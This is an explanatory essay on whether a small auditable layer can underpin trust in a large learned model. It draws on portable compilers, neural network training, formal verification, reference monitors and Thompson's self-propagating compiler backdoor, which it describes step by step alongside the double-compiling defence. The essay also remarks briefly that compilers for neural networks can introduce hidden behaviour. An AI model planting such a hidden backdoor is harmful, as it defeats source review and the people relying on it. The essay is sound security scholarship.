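# Can a small, auditable machine-dependent layer serve as a trusted base for a large learned system?

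## Compilers and learned models: the terms of the question

A compiler is a program that translates other programs into instructions for a particular kind of computer. Different kinds of computer need different instructions, so some part of every compiler depends on the machine. Since the 1960s, compiler writers have worked to keep that part small and separate. *A Retargetable Compiler for ANSI C* (Fraser and Hanson, 1991) describes lcc, a compiler for C. The part of lcc shared by all machines has about 8,800 lines. To move lcc to a new kind of processor, a programmer writes a few hundred more lines (377 to 522 in the versions that existed then) and leaves the shared part unchanged.

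Large AI systems also have a small part and a large part. People write the software that trains and runs a model, and its core can be short. The model itself consists of numbers, billions of them in many current systems, that a computer set by fitting them to data. No auditor can check those numbers line by line, as one would check a program. In lcc, a few hundred lines contain everything that depends on the machine. Could a few thousand checked lines of ordinary code similarly be the basis for trusting all of a model's numbers?

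The comparison starts with portability and ends with trust, which are different properties. *Portability of C Programs*, a Bell Labs paper on C and the UNIX operating system, defines a program as portable to the extent that moving it takes much less work than writing it afresh. Trust depends on what can go wrong, and a mistake in the 8,800 lines that nobody needed to change could cause lcc to mistranslate programs on every machine. A small part that programmers can replace is therefore not automatically one that everything else can rely on. That depends on what the small part does for the large one, and describing this precisely takes some vocabulary from both fields.

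### Source code, compilers and interpreters

A processor, the part of a computer that does the calculating, carries out a fixed set of simple instructions, such as fetching a number from memory, adding two numbers, or jumping to another place in the program if a result is zero. These instructions, encoded as numbers, are machine code. Each family of processors has its own set, so machine code cannot move between different computers without translation, as Weber State University's *Machine Code* explains. Few people write machine code by hand. Most programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Python, and use another program to translate it.

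*Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book about the C compiler lcc, follows one small function through compilation. The function, named "round", takes a number f and returns f + 0.5 as a whole number, so C discards whatever comes after the decimal point. Given 2.7, it computes 3.2 and returns 3. lcc first splits the text into words and symbols, then checks that the addition makes sense for these kinds of number, and then builds a small graph of operations: fetch f, add 0.5, cut off the fraction, return. This graph is lcc's intermediate code, a simple language that sits between the portable part of a compiler and the part that depends on the machine. Finally, the code generator turns the intermediate code into instructions for a particular processor. For an Intel 386, it selects one instruction to load f, one to add 0.5, and one to truncate the sum and store it. A code generator for a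 different processor would start from the same kind of graph and select different instructions.

Given −2.7, the same function computes −2.2 and returns −2, although the nearest whole number is −3. The error is in the source code, not in lcc. A compiler's task is to preserve what the source code means, and this code means something slightly different from what the function's name suggests.

Intermediate code saves a great deal of work. *A Map of the Territory*, a chapter of *Crafting Interpreters*, explains that supporting three languages on three kinds of processor would take nine separate compilers, but only three front ends and three back ends if they share an intermediate code.

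An interpreter reads a program and carries out its instructions directly, one at a time, without first translating them into machine code. Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Compilers* defines an interpreter with the formula I(P, x) = P(x), which means that an interpreter I, given a program P and data x, produces the result of running P on x. A processor also fits this definition because it interprets machine code in hardware.

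Interpreters can be very small. *INTCODE* (Richards, 1972) includes a complete one in an appendix, for a simple intermediate code that helped programmers move the language BCPL to new machines. The interpreter repeatedly fetches the next instruction, works out which number or memory location it refers to, and performs one of eight operations. Seven of these load, store, add, jump or call a function, and the eighth selects from some two dozen further operations, such as multiplication and comparison. A patient reader can check the interpreter in an afternoon. However, Richards estimated that interpreted programs ran about ten times slower than compiled ones.

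### Neural networks, weights and training

A neural network is a long calculation in which people choose the form but not the constants. Its basic unit multiplies each of several input numbers by a constant called a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces any negative number with zero. With that function, a unit with inputs 3 and 2 and weights 0.5 and −0.25 gets a sum of 1.5 − 0.5 and outputs 1. If the second weight changes to −1, the sum becomes −0.5 and the unit outputs 0. Many units that take the same inputs make up a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. The arithmetic operations are fixed, so what the network computes depends on the weights.

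A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes in text cut into tokens, which may be words, fragments of words or single characters, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Most language models are far too large to inspect, but in February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published one that a person can read in full. *microgpt* describes a single file of 200 lines of Python, with no outside libraries, that trains and runs a small GPT, the type of network that gave ChatGPT its name. The network has 4,192 weights and learns from a list of about 32,000 first names to produce new strings of letters that look like names.

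Training sets the weights. They start as random numbers, and the program then repeats a short cycle, which an *educational guide* to microgpt describes step by step. The program picks a name from the list and has the network predict each character from the ones before it. It scores each prediction with a number called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the character that came next. The loss is about 3.0 for a probability of 0.05, about 0.7 for 0.5, and zero for 1. The program then averages the losses over the name.

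It then works out, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight were slightly larger. As *the annotated microgpt* points out, this means 4,192 derivatives at every step. The program obtains them all by keeping a record of each operation it performed and working backwards through the record, a method known as backpropagation. Finally it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

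new weight = old weight − η × (change in loss per unit change in the weight),

where η is a small number such as 0.01. microgpt uses a refinement called Adam, which adjusts the size of each step according to a running record of that weight's recent derivatives. Then the cycle starts again with the next name.

Nobody writes down a rule that a "q" usually precedes a "u". If the trained network behaves as though it followed such a rule, the rule exists only as a pattern in the weights. The same 200 lines would produce street names if the training data were a list of street names. Such a network is a learned component, meaning a part of a system whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from written instructions.

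Running the trained network is simpler than training it, because the weights no longer change. microgpt feeds in a marker for the start of a name and computes through the layers to get a probability for each possible first character. It draws one at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next character until it draws the marker for the end. Raising a setting called temperature makes the results more varied and stranger, while at low values the program nearly always draws the most likely characters. Large language models generate their answers in essentially the same way, though some have hundreds of billions of weights. The runtime is the ordinary software that carries out these operations on hardware.

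*Lessons From Microgpt* (2026) quotes a note at the top of Karpathy's file: "This file is the complete algorithm. Everything else is just efficiency." That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to audit a small layer, but most of the software in a working system is there for efficiency. Karpathy's earlier project nanochat is a full chatbot in the style of ChatGPT, with code for training, inference (running the trained model) and a web page to talk to it. It takes around 8,000 lines, according to Willison's *nanochat* (2025). That count excludes PyTorch, the large software library that does nanochat's arithmetic.

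The formula I(P, x) = P(x) also applies to a neural network if P is the prescribed arithmetic together with the weights, x is the text a user types, and the interpreter I is the runtime. However, a programmer wrote Richards's P to do something in particular, while training produced the language model's P by searching for low loss.

### Specification, testing and formal proof

Trusting software means trusting it to meet a specification, which is a precise statement of correct behaviour that is independent of the software being judged. A short specification for sorting a list of numbers requires that, for every input list, the output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers, each appearing as often as in the input. Both conditions are necessary, because a routine that always returned an empty list would satisfy the first, and one that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the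 second.

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the right answers. Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of a course on verified algorithms, includes one test of its sorting routine. Given the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5, the routine correctly returns 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 9. This shows that it works on that list, but there are infinitely many possible lists, so almost all of them remain untried however many tests a programmer runs.

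A formal proof is an argument in a strict logical language, with steps small enough for a computer to check, and it covers every input at once. Insertion sort suits this kind of proof because it sets the first number aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the first number where it belongs. The proof first shows that inserting a number into an ordered list yields an ordered list that contains the new number and all the old ones. An empty list is already in order. If the routine correctly sorts every list of a given length, it also correctly sorts every list one number longer, since it only adds one insertion. The routine is therefore correct for lists of any length.

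The difference has mattered in practice. TimSort is the default sorting routine in Python, Java and Android, and it runs on billions of devices. In 2013 de Gouw and de Boer, with colleagues in the Netherlands and Germany, tried to prove the Java version correct and failed because it contained an error. TimSort divides a list into sorted stretches and records their lengths in a table. The table's size depends on each length being greater than the next two combined, but the routine enforced this only for the last three entries. Given lengths of 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30, it merges 25 and 20 into 45, finds that 80 is greater than 45 + 30, and stops, although 120 is less than 80 + 45. Enough of these violations overflow the table and crash the program. In one demonstration, this took a specially constructed list of about 67 million items, which ordinary testing would be very unlikely to find. The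 team extended the check to four entries and proved that the fix works. The proof has more than two million logical steps, thousands of which people had to supply by hand.

One can prove that a program meets its specification, but, as the Princeton chapter warns, one cannot prove that the specification is the right one. The chapter therefore defines "in order" twice, once by comparing neighbours and once by comparing any two positions in the list, and has the student prove that the definitions agree. This proof raises confidence in both definitions, although they could still share a mistake.

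A specification is also useful without any proof about the program. *Specifications in Practice*, another set of course notes, applies the two sorting conditions to individual finished lists, and the computer checks each one by calculation. The check works whichever routine produced the list, even if nobody understands how it works.

### Two readings of the question

On one reading, the small layer is an executing layer that runs the learned component, and we trust it to satisfy I(P, x) = P(x), meaning that the output is what these weights and this arithmetic prescribe for this input, whatever the hardware. On the other, it is a checking layer that accepts or rejects what the learned component produces, and we trust it to accept nothing that violates the specification.

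Suppose someone trains a neural network to sort lists. A perfect executing layer guarantees that each output list is computed from the network's weights as prescribed. If the network was badly trained and sorts lists incorrectly, the guarantee still holds, just as lcc faithfully translates a function that rounds −2.7 to −2. A checking layer needs only a few lines of code to confirm that neighbouring numbers are in order and that each number occurs as often as in the input. It would catch a bad list whether the fault lay in the weights or the runtime, but it could not produce a correct one, so if the network always failed, the user would get only rejections. Sorting is an unusually easy case because its specification fits into two sentences.

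The two readings require different evidence. For an executing layer, one needs to know how closely the runtime's arithmetic matches the network's mathematical definition, whether the match survives a change of hardware, and how much code has to be right for it to hold. For a checking layer, one needs to know whether a specification exists for the task, whether it captures what people want, how often the checker has let errors through, and how much time and computation each check takes. The two kinds of layer also have different trusted computing bases, where the trusted computing base for a property is all the parts that must work correctly for that property to hold. A proof that a runtime multiplies correctly doesn't show that a model's answers are good, and a checker can catch every bad answer without showing that the runtime is correct.

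## How portable compilers confine what depends on the machine

Martin Richards designed the programming language BCPL in the 1960s. He and others moved it to many kinds of computer, as McJones records in an online archive of BCPL documents. The portable part of its compiler translates BCPL into an intermediate code called OCODE. For each new machine, a programmer supplies routines for reading and writing files, along with either a program that translates OCODE or an executing layer that runs it.

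### OCODE and a worked example

OCODE is the language of an imaginary computer, which Richards called the abstract BCPL machine in *Bootstrapping the BCPL Compiler using INTCODE* (1973). This machine keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile of numbers that grows and shrinks only at the top.

The language has fewer than 60 kinds of statement. Nine deal with variables, because BCPL has three kinds of storage and each needs one statement to load a value, one to load an address and one to store a new value. Another 19 cover arithmetic, comparison and logic, five load constants, and one fetches the contents of an address. Most of the rest handle procedure calls and jumps, or give directions to the code generator.

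Richards's example is the expression x/y + z, where the three variables occupy positions 4, 5 and 6 in the memory set aside for the current function. In OCODE it becomes

LP 4 LP 5 DIV LP 6 PLUS

LP loads the value at the given position onto the stack. DIV removes the top two numbers, divides the lower by the upper and puts the result back. PLUS does the same with addition. BCPL works in whole numbers, so division discards any remainder. If x is 17, y is 5 and z is 2, the stack changes as follows.

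| Statement | What it does | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|
| LP 4 | loads x | 17 |
| LP 5 | loads y | 17, 5 |
| DIV | divides 17 by 5 | 3 |
| LP 6 | loads z | 3, 2 |
| PLUS | adds 3 and 2 | 5 |

Nothing here depends on a particular processor. A code generator for a machine with many registers (storage places inside the processor) can keep the whole stack in them, and an interpreter can keep it in ordinary memory, but both must produce 5. BCPL makes this easier than most languages would because its only data type is the machine word. Every value takes up the same amount of space, so the portable part can decide where each variable goes.

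OCODE was also used for languages other than BCPL. Firth's *The Ocode Machine* lists compilers that translate five languages, including Fortran and Algol 60, into a later version of OCODE. It also lists code generators for machines as different as the Intel 8080 and the VAX-11.

### Moving the compiler to a new machine

At first, anyone who wanted BCPL on a new machine received the compiler as both BCPL source and OCODE. They wrote a simple code generator, used it to turn the OCODE into machine code, and added routines for input and output. Richards found that programmers who had never used BCPL often took longer than expected and made strategic errors in designing the code generator. Part of the trouble was that OCODE is designed to allow fast code, which a first version doesn't need. Richards therefore translated OCODE into a simpler code called INTCODE.

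The INTCODE machine calculates with two registers, A and B. Loading a number into A moves A's old contents into B. One of the machine's eight functions, X, selects from 23 basic operations by number. The example expression can be written as

LIP4 LIP5 X6 LIP6 X8

LIP4 puts 17 into A. LIP5 moves the 17 to B and puts 5 into A, and X6 divides B by A, which leaves 3 in A. LIP6 moves the 3 to B and puts 2 into A, and X8 adds them to make 5.

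To move the compiler, a programmer first rewrites two short programs in any suitable language: an assembler, which reads INTCODE text into memory, and the interpreter. Richards estimated that this takes about two days in machine code, and that the two programs together are four to six times smaller than a typical code generator. The programmer then prepares a library for input and output. Some of it is hand-written INTCODE, and the rest comes with the kit and needs small corrections for the new machine's word length. The interpreter also needs some extra operations, because the 23 basic ones can't open a file or read a character. Richards estimated five to ten extra operations, although the interpreter Richards published has 14.

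The interpreter can then run the supplied compiler, which is about 1,000 lines of INTCODE. The compiler has options for printing each character and symbol as it reads them, because the part that splits text into symbols is usually the first to need testing. Once that part works, according to Richards, the rest usually works immediately. BCPL then runs on the new machine, but slowly, so the programmer writes a proper code generator in BCPL and uses it to translate the compiler itself into machine code.

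Programmers still use this method. Until 2022, building the compiler for the language Zig required an older compiler of 80,000 lines of C++. Kelley (2022), in *Goodbye to the C++ Implementation of Zig*, describes how two programmers replaced it with a copy of the new compiler in WebAssembly, an intermediate code that many systems can run, and 4,000 lines of portable C to run it. The compiler needs only 23 functions from the operating system to compile itself. The first interpreter took several hours to do what machine code does in about five seconds, so they switched to translating the WebAssembly into C. Kelley acknowledges that nobody can now build Zig from source code alone.

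### One wrong division

With x = −17 in the example, the exact quotient is −3.4, so integer division must return −3 or −4. Suppose BCPL programmers rely on rounding towards zero, which gives −3, but one machine's interpreter rounds down to −4. Then x/y + z is −4 + 2 = −2 on that machine and −3 + 2 = −1 on all the others.

The portable part of the compiler is correct and produces the same INTCODE as before. But it turns every division in every BCPL program into the same operation, X6, so any program that divides a negative number can go wrong on this machine. Some failures won't look like rounding errors, because programs often assume that the quotient times the divisor, plus the remainder, gives back the original number. If the remainder operation still returns −2, as it should when division rounds towards zero, the sum is −4 × 5 − 2 = −22 instead of −17.

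The fault can even survive the replacement of the interpreter. The new code generator is itself a BCPL program, and the interpreter runs it the first time. If it divides a negative number while working out an address, the wrong address goes into the machine code it produces. (Someone who wanted to hide code in a compiler on purpose could use the same route.)

Real compilers have made this kind of mistake. Shifting a binary number two places to the right divides it by four, and processors shift much faster than they divide, so compilers often replace the division with a shift. For negative numbers, though, the usual kind of shift rounds down. *Beware* (rpw3, 1984), a message to an online discussion group, gives the example of −5, which yields −1 when divided by 4 and −2 when shifted. The message also asserts that many compilers got this wrong, but doesn't name any. Modern compilers add instructions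 to correct the result, as *dividing to conquer* demonstrates for division by 512. These instructions follow the rules of C, though a programmer who sees them may think the compiler has been careless.

Richards's definition of INTCODE doesn't say which way division should round. The published BCPL interpreter implements X6 as "A := B / A", so a version rewritten in another language uses that language's division. According to Microsoft (2005), the C standard left the rounding of negative quotients open until a 1999 revision required rounding towards zero. In 1985, two people could have compiled the same C version of the interpreter with different compilers and obtained different quotients, such as −3 and −4, without either contradicting Richards. Neither result could be called an error until someone had decided how division should round.

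In one respect the arrangement helps. Once someone notices the fault, correcting one line of the interpreter corrects every program that runs on it.

### How much code depends on the machine

The shared part of lcc had about 8,800 lines in 1991. In *A lean retargetable C compiler*, Fraser and Hanson (1995) reported about 12,000 shared lines for a later version, plus about 700 for each kind of processor. A further 1,000 lines belong to a tool that builds code generators from rules.

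Fraser and Hanson reported that in the 1991 version, the hand-written part for the Motorola 68020 processor included 145 rules, which a 1,285-line program expanded into a code generator of 8,301 lines. An auditor who reads the rules instead of the code generator must also trust the program that expands them.

The portable C compiler from Bell Labs has a larger machine-dependent share. In *A Tour Through the Portable C Compiler*, Johnson counted the lines in the version for the Interdata 8/32, a 32-bit computer of the 1970s. Pass 1, which analyses the C program, had about 4,600 lines, of which 600 were machine-dependent. Pass 2, which generates most of the code, had 3,400 lines, of which 1,000 were machine-dependent. The overall share was 20 percent, compared with 22 percent in the version for an IBM machine and 25 percent in the version for a Honeywell.

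Johnson called these figures "sufficiently misleading as to be almost meaningless", since a programmer can convert much of the machine-dependent code almost mechanically, while some of it takes hard intellectual effort. Johnson and Ritchie (1978), in *Portability of C Programs and the UNIX System*, add that in many machine-dependent functions only a third or a half of the lines differ between machines. They found that the hardest part of a move was understanding C, the new machine and code generation well enough to make the changes.

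Modern production compilers are much larger. LLVM is a compiler framework that many languages use, including C and Rust. Berger, Briles and colleagues (2025), in *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*, put LLVM's back ends at about a million lines of C++. That total covers all the processors LLVM supports and the code their back ends share, so any single back end is smaller.

A back end can still be small if slower programs are acceptable. Schwarz, Kamm and Engelke (2025), in *TPDE*, describe a compiler for LLVM's intermediate code with 7,500 lines, about 1,700 of which are specific to the two processor families it supports. Their previous attempt needed 12,800 lines, of which 11,600 were machine-specific. They reduced the machine-specific code by defining most operations in C or C++ and having LLVM translate these fragments into machine instructions ahead of time. A tool then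 builds the translated fragments into the new compiler. This greatly reduces the programmer's work but helps an auditor less, because mistakes in LLVM's translation of a fragment would carry over into the new compiler.

| Compiler | Shared lines | Machine-dependent lines | Machine-dependent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| lcc, 1995 | about 12,000 | about 700 per processor | about 5% |
| Portable C compiler, pass 1 | 4,000 | 600 | 13% |
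| Portable C compiler, pass 2 | 2,400 | 1,000 | 29% |
| TPDE's LLVM compiler | 5,800 | 1,700 for two processor families | 23% |
| Its predecessor | 1,200 | 11,600 | 91% |

### Why a programmer can check the layer separately

Someone can write and test an INTCODE interpreter without understanding the BCPL compiler, because the interpreter receives only INTCODE. It has to implement only the eight functions, the 23 operations and the extra ones for files. lcc's boundary is also narrow, because its intermediate code allows only 108 combinations of its 36 basic operators and nine basic types. Fraser and Hanson explain that one of lcc's back ends checks whether the intermediate code matches a grammar of valid expressions, and generates no code itself. A programmer can therefore also check what the shared part sends across the boundary.

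Each INTCODE operation has a written description, and a new interpreter can also be checked against the published one. The description and the published interpreter differ slightly on "jump if true". In the description by Richards, this operation jumps whenever A is not zero. The published interpreter flips every bit of A and jumps if the result counts as false. BCPL represents true as a word of all ones and false as zero, and both versions behave identically for those two values. But if A holds 5, flipping the bits gives −6, which also counts as true, so the interpreter does not jump even though the description requires it to. According to a comment in the listing, the program had already run on an IBM 370. The interpreter is so short that a reader can find this discrepancy in a few minutes.

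The compiler itself is a large test of the layer, since it exercises most of it and its output is easy to compare. Zig's developers use the compiler to compile itself twice and get exactly the same bytes both times. This is good evidence that ordinary operations work, but it would probably not expose an interpreter that divides negative numbers incorrectly, because a compiler has little reason to divide them. Somebody has to write a separate test for that case, and with a few dozen operations in the layer, it is practical to check each one for similar cases.

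Johnson and Ritchie had ordered the Interdata without any software, so they had less to start with when they brought C to it. They first ran short tests of function calls, sometimes stepping through one instruction at a time. They then ran simple games, which do a lot of complicated computing with very little input and output, and found several compiler bugs. Later they ran tens of thousands of lines of existing C through the compiler.

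Johnson and Ritchie also designed the compiler to reject a program when it could not establish that its translation was correct. As it emits instructions, it keeps a model of the expression and the registers, and each instruction simplifies the expression as specified in a table. If no sequence of instructions reduces the expression to nothing, the compiler stops with an error. It was working within a couple of weeks of the machine's arrival, and bugs in it took up very little time over the next several months. The table has to match the real machine, though, and many of the bugs that did occur came from human mistakes such as misreading the manual. Johnson and Ritchie also could not show in advance that the compiler would accept every legal program. Testing was the best method they had, short of a proof that the compiler preserves meaning.

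Their work on the UNIX operating system is the best evidence that errors concentrate in the code that changes. Only 350 of the roughly 7,000 lines of C in the main part of the system differed between the old machine and the Interdata. Another 800 lines, in assembly code, had to be completely rewritten. The great majority of the bugs were in those 800 lines, and few problems appeared in the code that stayed the same. But the most troublesome bugs came from a dependence on the old compiler rather than from mistakes in the new code. The routines that switch between running programs relied on a detail of how that compiler saved registers, and no correct version of them was possible on the Interdata. The pair redesigned them after months of intermittent failures.

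Connections to the operating system cause a similar difficulty today. The developer of Wastrel, a program that translates WebAssembly into C, spent two days on the instructions and two and a half weeks on WASI, the standard functions WebAssembly programs use to reach files and other services. wingolog's *wastrel, a profligate implementation of webassembly* (2025) attributes the longer time partly to gaps in the WASI specification, which mean that correct behavior is, in practice, whatever existing compilers do. WASI took only a couple of thousand lines, so its size was not the main problem.

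### What makes the layer grow

Richards wrote that INTCODE "in itself, does not make the language portable". BCPL was easy to move because it requires so little of a machine. Each new kind of number would add about 21 statements, three for each of the three kinds of storage and about 12 for arithmetic and comparison, so two new kinds would add about 42. If they took up different amounts of space on different machines, the code generator would also have to allocate the space, and OCODE would become more complicated still. Richards expected a version of BCPL with real numbers in two sizes to need nearly 120 statements, about twice as many as before. BCPL left real numbers out because many programs don't need them. A neural network does little but arithmetic on real numbers, so a layer that executes one can't leave them out.

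Algol 68, a much richer language of the same period, would need a larger and more complicated abstract machine. Richards thought an interpreter might still help port the language, but that the advantage would be smaller.

Restricting the range of machines is another way to keep the layer small. In *A Practical Tool Kit for Making Portable Compilers*, Tanenbaum, van Staveren and colleagues blamed the failure of earlier universal intermediate codes on attempts to cover every language and every machine. They designed their own code, EM, for a family of similar languages and for machines that address memory in 8-bit bytes. EM has nearly 150 instructions, but about 90 are abbreviations for common sequences of the others.

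Johnson notes that even a well-chosen intermediate code can't easily express the instructions at the start of each function or the initial values of variables in a form that suits every machine. Some conversions between types do nothing on most machines but are essential on a few, so a portable first pass would have to include them for every machine. Johnson instead allowed 600 lines of machine-dependent code in the first pass of the C compiler.

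The machine-dependent part also grows when the compiler has to produce faster code. Richards expected that a reasonable level of optimisation would make a larger proportion of the compiler machine-dependent. Some optimisers can still be shared between machines. Tanenbaum and colleagues put two before their back end, and both read and write EM, so they serve every machine. One of them applies about 400 replacement rules, such as turning four instructions that add 1 to a variable into a single instruction. The kit still needs another optimiser for the peculiarities of each processor. Given the same optimised intermediate code, Schwarz and colleagues' simpler back end produced programs that took about 1.5 times as long to run as those from LLVM's optimising back end on an Intel processor, and nearly 1.8 times as long on an Apple one.

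LLVM's extra machinery also creates more opportunities for error. Berger and colleagues built a tool that compares LLVM's intermediate code with the instructions it generates for 64-bit ARM processors, which are in most phones. They found 45 previously unknown bugs that made the back end produce wrong code. One affected an operation that replaces a single byte in a block of 16, at a position calculated while the program runs. LLVM's rules allow a useless result if the position is beyond the end of the block. The back end had reduced the operation to one instruction that wrote the byte without checking the position, so a position of 16 or more could overwrite unrelated memory. LLVM's developers fixed the bug by adding an instruction that keeps the position between 0 and 15.

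## When a small layer counts as a trusted base

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written on behalf of a panel of specialists, concluded that no commercial system could keep out a determined user who had permission to write programs. Every known attempt by expert teams to break into such systems had succeeded. Anderson added that a failed attempt would have shown very little, because a better team might still have got in. The panel wanted grounds for trust that didn't depend on the skill of past attackers.

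### Three conditions

Anderson proposed concentrating protection in one part of the system, the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor looks up what that program's user may do, and allows or refuses the attempt. The rules fit in a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, where an entry might be "read", "read and write", or nothing. The rest of the system can be large, badly written or even hostile, because it can reach data only through the monitor.

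A monitor can serve as a trusted base only if it checks every access attempt, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) equates the last condition with being able to prove the monitor correct.

Anderson applied the conditions to the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer, and its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confines each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a simple kind of monitoring. But programs need GCOS III to read and write files, and most of GCOS III runs with the memory check switched off, so some accesses go unchecked. Counting GCOS III itself as the monitor would not meet the conditions either, because it and its supporting software have 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into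 it several times.

Richards's INTCODE interpreter is easily small enough to count as a trusted base, and it handles every instruction when it runs the BCPL compiler. Whether it is safe from tampering depends on whether it checks the addresses at which programs store values. Without that check, a faulty or hostile program may be able to overwrite the interpreter.

### A base for one property

In the standard known as the Orange Book, the US Department of Defense (1985) defines the trusted computing base as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. The definition doesn't mention size, so if a system scatters its protection across the whole operating system, the whole operating system is the base. Every system that enforces a policy therefore has a trusted computing base, and its designers can only choose how large to make it. The Orange Book warns that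 confidence in the base falls as it grows. It gives lower ratings to systems whose makers added security afterwards, because the main evidence for them is testing.

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines the trusted base as a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security.

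The trusted base depends on what people want from the system. The Department of Defense notes that a system is secure only with respect to a specific policy. In *Security in Distributed Systems*, Lampson (2005) starts one example with the policy that a network should allow only outgoing web access, then derives a trusted base that includes a firewall.

Suppose a company's computer shows employees their payslips. A 50,000-line payroll program calculates each payslip from the employee's record, and a login program checks passwords. A 300-line guard, built like Anderson's monitor, lets programs read the current user's record and write to that user's screen, and allows nothing else. The same compiler translated all three programs into machine code.

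The company wants secrecy and accuracy, which have different trusted bases. Secrecy means that no employee can see another's pay, and accuracy means that every payslip shows the right amount for the person named on it.

| Part | In the base for secrecy? | In the base for accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | yes | yes |
| Guard | yes | yes, since it stops programs from changing the records |
| Login program | yes | no |
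| Payroll program | no | yes |
| Compiler | yes, for the guard and login program | yes, for the guard and payroll program |

If the payroll program miscalculates tax, the payslips are wrong but still secret, because the program never receives anyone else's record. Secrecy fails if the login program logs Ben in as Ana, because he then sees her payslip, even though it shows the correct amount. With the guard, the company can leave 50,000 lines out of the trusted base for secrecy, but all of them remain in the base for accuracy.

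The secrecy property also needs careful wording, because a hostile payroll program could slow the computer down in a pattern while Ana uses it and read the pattern while Ben uses it. The Orange Book calls this a covert timing channel. The guard checks only files and screens, so the company would need a larger base or a better argument to rule out such signals.

In *Granite*, Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) give such an argument for a different timing leak, in which an encryption program's running time reveals something about its secret data. They proved that one encryption program leaks nothing this way on a processor they designed, and a computer checked the whole proof, from the program down to the circuit design. Someone who relies on the result therefore doesn't have to audit the processor's design or the agreed rules about which operations may affect timing. That person still depends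 on the wording of the final theorem, the proof checker, which could have flaws, and the factory that makes the chip. The theorem covers timing measured in whole clock cycles but not power consumption, so the trusted base for a property about power still includes the processor's design.

### From a checked layer to a trusted compiler

It is tempting to reason about a portable compiler in the way that Anderson reasoned about the monitor:

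1. The machine-dependent layer is small.
2. Someone has checked that it does what its description requires.
3. The rest of the compiler reaches the machine only through this layer.
4. Therefore we can trust the whole compiler.

The INTCODE interpreter is small, and it can be checked once someone has decided how division should round. Everything goes through it at first, but this ends when the programmer translates the compiler into machine code and no longer needs the interpreter.

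Even if all three claims hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because they establish only that I(P, x) = P(x), where P is now the supplied compiler and x is the program it translates. Trusting the translation also requires semantic preservation, which means that the translated program does only what its source program allows. Semantic preservation is a property of P, the large portable part, and checking the interpreter provides no evidence for it.

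Suppose the portable part translates "less than or equal to" as "less than". A program that should add up the whole numbers from 1 to 10 then stops at 9 and gives 45 instead of 55. Even an interpreter with no bugs would give 45 on every machine, so comparing results from different machines wouldn't expose the mistake.

Anderson's monitor can do more than an interpreter because it can refuse requests that aren't allowed by a table of what each user may do. Somebody wrote that table independently of the programs the monitor controls. An interpreter has only the definition of INTCODE, in which "less than" and "less than or equal to" are both valid operations, so it has no way to check which one the BCPL programmer wrote.

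### A change that is absent from the source

Someone who reads the compiler's source code can at least see a mistake like this. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how a deliberate change can be invisible in that code.

The method relies on a normally harmless property of compilers written in their own language, which is that they can keep using information that is no longer in their source. In C, \v stands for the vertical tab, a character whose code number is 11. When someone first adds \v to the C compiler, they have to write the number 11 in the compiler's source. Once that version is compiled, they can replace the 11 with \v, because the compiler's executable, the machine-code version that runs, already contains the number and passes it on to every new version.

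Thompson passed on a backdoor in the same way. He changed the compiler to recognise the UNIX login program and compile it so that it also accepted a password he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second change that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes into the new executable. He compiled the altered source once and then deleted the changes from it. After that, the clean source still produced a corrupted compiler, which produced a corrupted login program, and no source code contained any trace of the changes.

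Thompson actually built the compiler backdoor. In *trusting trust code*, Cox (2023) reported that Thompson had sent him the original program, which Cox annotated and published. Cox also wrote a simulator that can run the altered login program.

The idea of this kind of backdoor predates Thompson's lecture. He credited it to an Air Force critique of Multics, an early operating system, but couldn't name the document. Cox's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) refers to an Air Force report of June 1974, which suggested that buyers require source code so that they could inspect a system on delivery, and raised such a backdoor as a possible obstacle. Two years earlier, Anderson had written that the builders of a secure system must either certify their compilers as free of such trapdoors or check the output independently. The Orange Book still left compiler correctness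 to future systems beyond its highest class.

Now imagine that Richards's kit for BCPL had contained a change of this kind. A programmer on a new machine writes the interpreter by hand, so the interpreter is honest. The compiler arrives as INTCODE with the change already in it. The interpreter runs the compiler exactly as supplied, and when the compiler translates its own BCPL source into machine code, the change goes into the result. The programmer would find nothing wrong in the interpreter or the BCPL source. The only place to find the change would be the compiler's 1,000 or so lines of INTCODE, which are much harder to read. (Compilers that prepare neural networks for particular hardware can introduce hidden behaviour too.)

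Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that the same attack would work in an assembler or in microcode (the instructions inside a processor), and that it becomes harder to detect at each lower level.

### Comparing an executable with its source

One can detect Thompson's change without writing everything oneself. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a method that uses a second, unrelated compiler to check whether a compiler's executable came from its supposed source code.

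First, they compile the source with the second compiler. The resulting executable should behave as the source specifies, though its instructions differ from those in the suspect executable because the two compilers choose instructions differently. They then use this executable to compile the same source again, and compare the new executable with the suspect one bit by bit.

The two files are identical if the suspect contains no hidden change, because compilers that behave the same way produce the same output from the same source. If the suspect does contain one, the new executable lacks it, and the files differ. The comparison requires a compiler that produces the same output every time it translates the same source, as most do apart from details such as recorded dates. If an earlier version of the compiler produced the suspect, the first step uses that version's source.

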